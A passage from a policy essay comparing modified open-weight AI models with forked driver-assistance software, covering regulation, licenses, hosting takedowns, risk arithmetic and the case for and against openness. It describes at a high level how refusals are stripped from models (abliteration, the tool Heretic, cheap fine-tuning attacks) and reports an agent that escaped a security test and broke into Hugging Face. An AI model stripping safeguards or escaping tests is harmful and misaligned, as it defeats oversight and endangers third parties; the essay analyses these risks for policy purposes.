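A company that fine-tunes this model with three passes through 10,000 support tickets of 500 tokens each would train on 15 million tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The table also includes a run of 305 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models.

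| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0003% |
| Long fine-tuning attack | 305 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.006% |
| Needed to become a provider | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 100% |

The company would have to fine-tune on more than 300,000 times as much text for the Act to treat it as a provider. Abliteration is even further below the threshold because it involves no training.

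The threshold works well for sparing small companies paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger. A hobbyist can remove every refusal from a model in an afternoon and stay far below the threshold, while a company that spends months teaching a model Finnish might come much closer to it without weakening any safeguard. Other laws still apply to what the hobbyist or a later user does with the modified model.

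The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. They would not have changed the one-third threshold, which is in the guidelines rather than the Act. In July 2026, AI Forensics described the EU as moving toward a separate ban on applications that undress people in photographs. Such a ban would be more relevant to abusive imagery, and would depend on what an application does, regardless of how much computing went into it.

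### The United States

American policy has favored open weights under two presidents. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, published a report that President Biden had ordered. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at the time, but did not rule out doing so later. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, compare it against set thresholds, and act if a model crossed them.

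President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan called for encouraging open models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but the House chairs' report does not contradict its account. It calls for building American alternatives and finding out which models companies are running.

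No federal law appears to prohibit publishing a model's weights or removing its refusals, but fraud, hacking and child abuse imagery are federal crimes whatever tool someone uses. The Take It Down Act of 2025 also made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

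State laws on AI safety mostly apply to the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It places the most duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In practice, it places none on someone who runs Heretic on a laptop.

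Britain has gone further with a 2025 government bill that would make it an offense to possess, create or distribute an AI model adapted to produce sexual images of children. Like a ban on defeat devices, the bill would cover the tool as well as its use and apply to private owners. The offense would not depend on how much computing power the modification used.

### Licenses and hosting sites

A developer can forbid some modifications in a model's license. Since 2024, Meta's terms for its newer Llama models have prohibited intentionally removing safety measures. By contrast, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people alter the model as they like. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with licenses allowing open use account for a shrinking share of downloads on Hugging Face, and that licenses with acceptable-use policies have mostly replaced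 open-use licenses.

These terms have not stopped people from removing refusals. Llama is the base for about half of the uncensored models from Western developers in 10a Labs' count, although many come from versions older than Meta's prohibition. To enforce a license, a developer has to identify whoever broke it, often an anonymous account in another country, and then decide whether a lawsuit is worth the money. Some license changes have nothing to do with safety. For example, the House chairs report that new Chinese licenses require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

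Hosting sites could act faster than courts. Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual material involving minors and sexual content made without consent, but the site lists thousands of models under the words "uncensored" and "abliterated". In May 2025, the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese alternative to Hugging Face.

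Removing a model from one site does not remove its copies elsewhere. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original model it counted 2.4 times on average, often under other accounts. An account called Triangle104 had published 936 of these copies and has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies remain in circulation. Some copies are also easier to get than the original, because a developer may require users to log in and accept its terms before downloading, while a third party who reposts the model may not.

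Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged versions, which 10a Labs sees as an opportunity to act. Action against a few such accounts would affect more copies than action against the thousand or so people who make the originals. It would mostly make the models less convenient, since anyone can compress one with free software. The inconvenience could still matter, because the number of programs using uncensored models grew when a site called Ollama made them easy to install, before Heretic increased the supply. But one of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored, so closing it would mostly hurt people who want ordinary models.

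### Nobody collects the crash reports

No public body appears to collect reports of harm from modified models the way NHTSA collects crash reports. California's emergency services office takes reports of critical safety incidents from the largest developers and from the public. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. But developers seldom learn what happens with downloaded copies, and the people who alter and share models generally have no duty to report.

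The IWF comes closest to filling the gap, but only for one kind of harm. An abusive image is at least visible evidence that someone used an image model, while a phishing email usually contains no sign that a model wrote it. The victim may report the theft to a bank or the police, who have little reason to ask which model wrote the email and usually no way to find out.

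## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

People on opposite sides of the debate over AI have used cars to make their case. In August 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the idea of a federal AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers and register vehicles. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, once wanted an agency to approve software as the government approves drugs. In *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 post on dri.es, he calls cars a better model because regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and a general AI model has too many uses for that.

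All three are about ordinary cars. An owner who installs a fork or fine-tunes a model raises different problems, and a lesson about one applies to the other only if both share the feature the lesson depends on.

### What the two cases share

Comma.ai can't withdraw openpilot's published code, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, can't withdraw that model's weights. Both have the most control just before release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. A regulator who wants any influence over an open-weight model has to act before release, whereas NHTSA normally looks for defects after a car goes on sale.

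Testers can remove an open model's refusals and measure what it can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Tech Policy Press describes a common objection that testing open models is pointless because bad actors will strip out the safeguards anyway. This objection doesn't apply to tests like OpenAI's, but it is a good argument against relying on tests of the safeguards.

Changes made for innocent reasons can weaken safety in both cases. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained several models on harmless demonstrations of how to use websites, then gave them harmful tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed 61.9% of these tasks, up from 23.8% before the training. A Qwen model refused more often after the training (12.7% of the time, up from 3.2%) but also completed four times as many harmful tasks, perhaps because it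 had become better at using websites. An owner who counted only refusals would have thought the model was safer. Comma.ai's testing rule for forks would also suit companies that fine-tune models, provided the tests measure the model's actions as well as its refusals.

Owners also remove safeguards that interfere with ordinary use. In another experiment, Hahm and colleagues forced their Llama model to begin every response with "I can't". It then refused every harmful web task, but its success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%, a loss few owners would accept. The researchers did much better by searching automatically for opening phrases that made the model refuse harmful tasks but still perform ordinary ones, which reduced performance by about 1.8%. For both models and driver monitoring, reducing false alarms gives honest owners less reason to switch a safeguard off. But it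 doesn't stop people who want harmful output from removing the safeguard, and hardly any drivers have a comparable aim.

Responsibility is hard to assign in both cases. For the Louisiana crash, it could fall on comma.ai, the fork's developer or the driver. An open-weight model may involve even more parties. Casper and colleagues note that people often modify and redistribute a model many times, across several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for a harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found no established norms for dividing responsibility between the developer and the user.

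Buytaert proposes that each party answer for the decisions it controls. The developer would be responsible for testing and release, the company that builds a product would be responsible for the data and tools the product can reach, and the user would be responsible for deliberate misuse. Car law is somewhat similar. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then causes a crash. The principle is sensible, but it is hard to apply to an anonymous volunteer who removes a model's refusals and gives away the result. That person controls a decisive step but may be impossible to identify and unable to pay damages.

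Too much liability for suppliers could also do harm. In *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) feared that lawsuits over owners' changes would push companies to build robots that nobody could alter. Calo suggested that Congress protect makers of open robots from suits over what consumers do with them, much as it protects gun makers and websites. This fits Buytaert's principle if the protection covers only what the owner changed, so that Comma.ai would still be liable for driver monitoring that failed as shipped.

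A supplier's warnings aren't binding in either case. Apilot's users can ignore its developer's advice to install official openpilot, and Kapoor and colleagues say that use restrictions on open models are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. A license term may give a model's developer grounds to sue, but a regulator shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

### What makes models harder to govern

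Openpilot's code is as easy to copy as a model and as hard to recall. Hardware slows the spread of a fork, because each new user needs a suitable device and a compatible car. The car is registered, the driver is licensed, and both are usually insured. These arrangements limit the number of users and give investigators someone to contact after a crash, though nobody designed them to catch forks. Someone who downloads a modified model needs only a computer or an account with a company that rents them. Rules that work through registration, inspection or insurance therefore have no ready-made equivalent for models.

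The chip that runs the model is the closest equivalent to a vehicle. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes building oversight into chips, which could keep records of training runs and limit large computing jobs that cannot be verified. This might help with the biggest models. But Gomes also cites an experiment in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites another in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. A chip that blocked jobs this small would also block much ordinary work. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware and civil liberties are further obstacles.

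Insurance might work for some owners, but a fraudster would not buy a policy. Calo considered policies for individual robots, with premiums that depend on how much harm each robot could do. An insurer could offer something similar to a company that runs a fine-tuned customer service model, because the company has customers who might sue and assets to protect.

Distance makes harm from models harder to trace. A crash leaves a damaged car at a particular place, while the victim of a phishing email may live on a different continent from the sender. Safety agencies that wait for complaints before acting, as NHTSA often does, would see little of the harm.

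A copy of FrogPilot drives one car at a time, but one modified copy of a model can serve many people, or let one person do the work of many. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes an operator who used 12 AI agents to target organizations in 11 countries. The case shows how far one person can reach with AI agents, whether or not anyone had modified the models behind them. But a popular public service is easier to find than thousands of private copies, so it makes sense to start enforcement with public services.

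Openpilot's safeguard, the panda, is separate from its driving model, while a language model's refusals depend on the same weights that owners fine-tune. A separate safeguard is better for honest owners, but it offers little protection against someone determined to remove it, who can edit the panda's code or run a language model without its filter.

The last difference is that a driver who disables monitoring shares the danger of a crash, while a person who uses a model to defraud strangers shares none of the harm. That danger gives even a careless driver some reason to watch the road. Better information about risk may change how drivers behave, but it won't deter people who misuse models deliberately, and it could even help them by showing which models work best. A company that fine-tunes a model carelessly falls between these cases. Its own customers may suffer, so warnings and liability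 could influence it.

### What makes models easier to govern

Much of what a model writes can't hurt anyone until a person acts on it. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and persuade its reader, and a thief then has to move the money. Each step gives someone a chance to intervene. Kapoor and colleagues point out that information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack, and that stronger defenses may be available at later stages. There are no such checks for a car on a highway. Except in the case of abusive images, policymakers can therefore reduce harm from models without controlling the models, by improving defenses at banks, email providers and laboratories.

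A developer can also leave a dangerous ability out of a model. Any useful car can reach a deadly speed, but a model can summarize contracts without being able to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. Policymakers could therefore ask developers to filter certain subjects out of the training data and leave owners free to change everything else, an option that car regulators lack. This would work better against the risk of biological weapons than against hacking.

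Most modified models probably injure no one. The same is true of modified cars, since nearly all trips end without a crash, but model owners often do things that carry almost no physical risk, such as writing fiction. A ban on modifying models would mostly affect these owners. Laws against particular uses, or against tools built for them, such as models adapted to make sexual images of children, would affect far fewer of them.

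### When the model acts by itself

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, compared cars with language models in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that both make statistical guesses, but that a language model may produce nonsense while "a self-driving car can kill you". Calo had made a similar distinction between robots and personal computers, on the grounds that only robots can injure people directly.

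That distinction has weakened, because people now use models as agents. An agent is a program that lets a model work toward a goal by using tools, such as a browser or a database. An agent with permission to send payments or delete files can do so before anyone reads the model's output. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's own models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A modified agent is more like a modified car than a modified chatbot, because it acts quickly and a person is often supposed to supervise it.

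Owners can make an agent less safe without changing its weights. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested "skills", which are written guidance for particular tasks. In 15 combinations of models and tests, adding harmless skills raised accuracy on ordinary tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but also raised the rate of unsafe actions in response to harmful requests by 10.3 points. The rate of fully completed harmful tasks rose by only 6.1 points, so counting only completed tasks would have missed some of the unsafe actions. Adding such skills is like installing a driver-assistance fork that adds a convenient feature but also weakens a safety check.

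Permissions can limit an AI agent in the same way that the panda limits a car's steering. Buytaert points out that a model can write a command to delete a database, but the command runs only if the agent, the computer and the database allow it. Permissions can even be stronger than the panda's limits, because a bank can set a spending limit on its own servers, where the agent's owner can't edit it. The limit would still apply if the owner switched to a more reckless model. But permissions protect only systems that the agent uses legitimately. If someone sends an agent to break into a stranger's network, the stranger has to rely on the network's own security.

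The driver studies also give reason to doubt human approval as a safeguard. Someone who has approved 200 harmless actions may well approve the next one without reading it, much as drivers stop watching a system that rarely fails. An agent that asks before every step would also annoy its owner, who might then turn the requests off. Requiring approval only for a few actions that are hard to undo would probably work better.

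### The same expected harm, different policies

The harm to expect from a modified system in a year depends on four quantities:

expected harm = copies × use per copy × failure rate × severity

Use could be measured in miles driven or sessions with a model, and the failure rate is the chance of serious harm per mile or session. The table uses invented numbers, which give both systems the same expected harm.

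| | Modified driver assistance | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Use per copy per year | 10,000 miles | 1,000 sessions |
| Failure rate | 2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles | 3 disasters per trillion sessions |
| Severity | 1.5 deaths per crash | 10,000 deaths per disaster |
| Expected deaths per year | 3 | 3 |

The modified cars drive 100 million miles a year and have about two fatal crashes a year, so a regulator would expect to see about 20 in ten years. If the failure rate were 100 times higher, there would be about 200 fatal crashes in the first year, and the regulator would almost certainly notice. The regulator could reasonably allow the modification, collect good data and order changes if crashes proved too common. People would die while the regulator learned, but each failure would be limited to one crash.

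The modified model would have a 0.03% chance of causing a disaster in any given year, and so a 99.7% chance of causing none in ten years. If the failure rate were 100 times higher, expected deaths would rise from 3 to 300 a year, yet there would still be a 74% chance of ten years without a disaster. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is tolerable, and the first clear evidence that it isn't might be a disaster that kills 10,000 people.

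Uncertainty about the failure rate therefore matters more for the model. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate in the table is right and a 10% chance that the true rate is 100 times higher. Expected deaths are then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 300, or about 33 a year, and more than 90% of that total comes from the less likely case. Early crash data would soon show which rate was right for cars, but the regulator would have to estimate the model's danger in advance by testing what it can do without refusals. The regulator might then reasonably ask the developer to leave a dangerous ability out.

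The formula can overstate the benefit of removing copies if harm is deliberate. Removing the modified software from 90% of the cars that use it would cut expected deaths from 3 to about 0.3. Removing 90% of the copies of the model might reduce the risk of a disaster much less, because that risk might depend on a few determined people, who need only one copy and would look harder for it than anyone else. Takedowns by hosting sites could therefore reduce common harms like harassment while barely affecting the risk of a rare, very large harm.

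Buytaert would block a release only on clear evidence that it would make a catastrophe much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. This requirement addresses the objection that anyone can justify a ban by imagining a large enough disaster. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but expected one to do so eventually. The second condition is useful because a ban in one country may achieve little if the same weights are available from another. As the example shows, regulators can't wait for a record of past disasters, so they would have to rely on tests and expert judgment as evidence for the first condition.

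### Compared with what?

The failure rate should count only harm that would not have happened anyway. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating this marginal risk. Analysts first describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Next, they establish how much of the harm already occurs without open models and what defenses exist. They then look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenses could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of this analysis.

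The researchers assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. The first was fake sexual images. People had long made these with ordinary photo software, and one chatbot on Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 images of women. But open models let people with no special skill make such images of a particular person, often on a laptop or phone. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable and good defenses hard to find. The second case was finding software flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk low there because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too.

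The second verdict, from February 2024, depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defense not changing dramatically. Open-weight models can now turn published security fixes into working attacks, so analysts would have to repeat the assessment. The harm from closed models has also risen. Kashif (2026) reports in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* that an amateur hacked 14 companies with agents from two developers of closed models. Comparing an open model with a perfectly safe closed one would therefore exaggerate the difference.

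The same steps work for cars. A fork without driver monitoring adds little danger if its users would otherwise have fooled the factory system with a weight on the steering wheel, but more if they would have put up with the alerts. Nobody has published how many of its users would have done each, but researchers could survey them.

Critics object to how companies use the idea. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers have no shared baseline and often compare their models with their competitors'. Most mature safety-critical industries instead set a limit beforehand and check whether the risk remaining after safeguards falls within it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small increases in risk build up, a problem that also worried OpenAI's researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*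 says that a comparison made on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow, because others may fine-tune the model later.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't compare the risks of a release with its benefits, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It is a good way to find out how much an open model adds to a known threat. How much added risk to accept is a separate question that depends partly on what people gain from being able to modify models.

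### For and against a freedom to modify

The first argument for openness is that outsiders can examine the models. Much of what researchers know about how refusals fail comes from models they could download and retrain. They can also keep studying an open model indefinitely, while developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. Some research requires removing a safeguard. For example, Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behavior, including toxic speech, which would have been difficult with a filtered model.

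By August 2026, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed the open letter on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that many independent teams can find and repair flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience somewhat supports the second point. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) quotes the company as saying it detected and analyzed the July intrusion largely with its own AI.

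The signatories also want to avoid dependence on a few suppliers, much as owners of the discontinued Fisker Ocean benefit from software that doesn't come from the carmaker. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited by *Media Monitor* (2026). *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, makes the related argument that activists need such models to resist authoritarian governments. A model on an activist's own computer would be valuable if a government could pressure one company to change what everyone's model will discuss.

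Gomes adds that restrictions may push people toward suppliers and tools that nobody monitors. For example, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. The smuggling shows that some people evade controls, but not that the controls made things worse overall, since nobody knows how many chips would have been sold without them.

The case against releasing open models is that a release can't be undone and can harm people who never agreed to the risk. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense could take years. If so, giving both sides the same model would favor the attacker.

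The argument from repair is also weaker for models than for ordinary software. When volunteers fix a flaw in Drupal, website owners install the fix because they want to be safe. A developer can also publish an improved model, but a person who wants harmful answers will keep the old one. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue for looking beyond the comparison with open-source software and treating openness as something the law can adjust component by component.

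Supporters of openness reply that closed models aren't safe either. Outsiders can't inspect them properly, and a breach at one large supplier could affect everyone who relies on it. Researchers have also removed safety training from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts this, but says that when the weights are public, removal is far cheaper and can't be reversed. The developer of a closed model can also shut down an abuser's account, but only if it notices the abuse.

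Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that it has never released an open one. The letter's signatories include chipmakers, hosting companies and businesses that save money by using free models. Still, the two sides' stated positions are closer than the public argument suggests. The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, opposes banning open weights as a category, and wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

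Much then depends on what the tests require. Masnick complains in the rest of his headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good", and some tests would justify the complaint. No known safeguard survives unlimited fine-tuning, so a requirement that refusals always survive would rule out every open model. Most open models would pass a test of what a model can do once its refusals are gone. For those that fail, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that a model that can't be released safely should not be released at all. Sacks objects, according to Kahn, that the most advanced AI is "too powerful to centralize". But a rule that applied to only a few dangerous abilities would leave most of the power to modify models with the people who have it now.

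The freedom to modify doesn't have to include the freedom to distribute. Researchers can remove a model's refusals and publish what they learn without uploading the altered weights, as OpenAI did, and a driver can edit openpilot without offering the result to strangers. Withholding the weights would make the work harder for other researchers to check. Limiting distribution would also be less effective than it might seem, because owners could still remove refusals themselves with Heretic.
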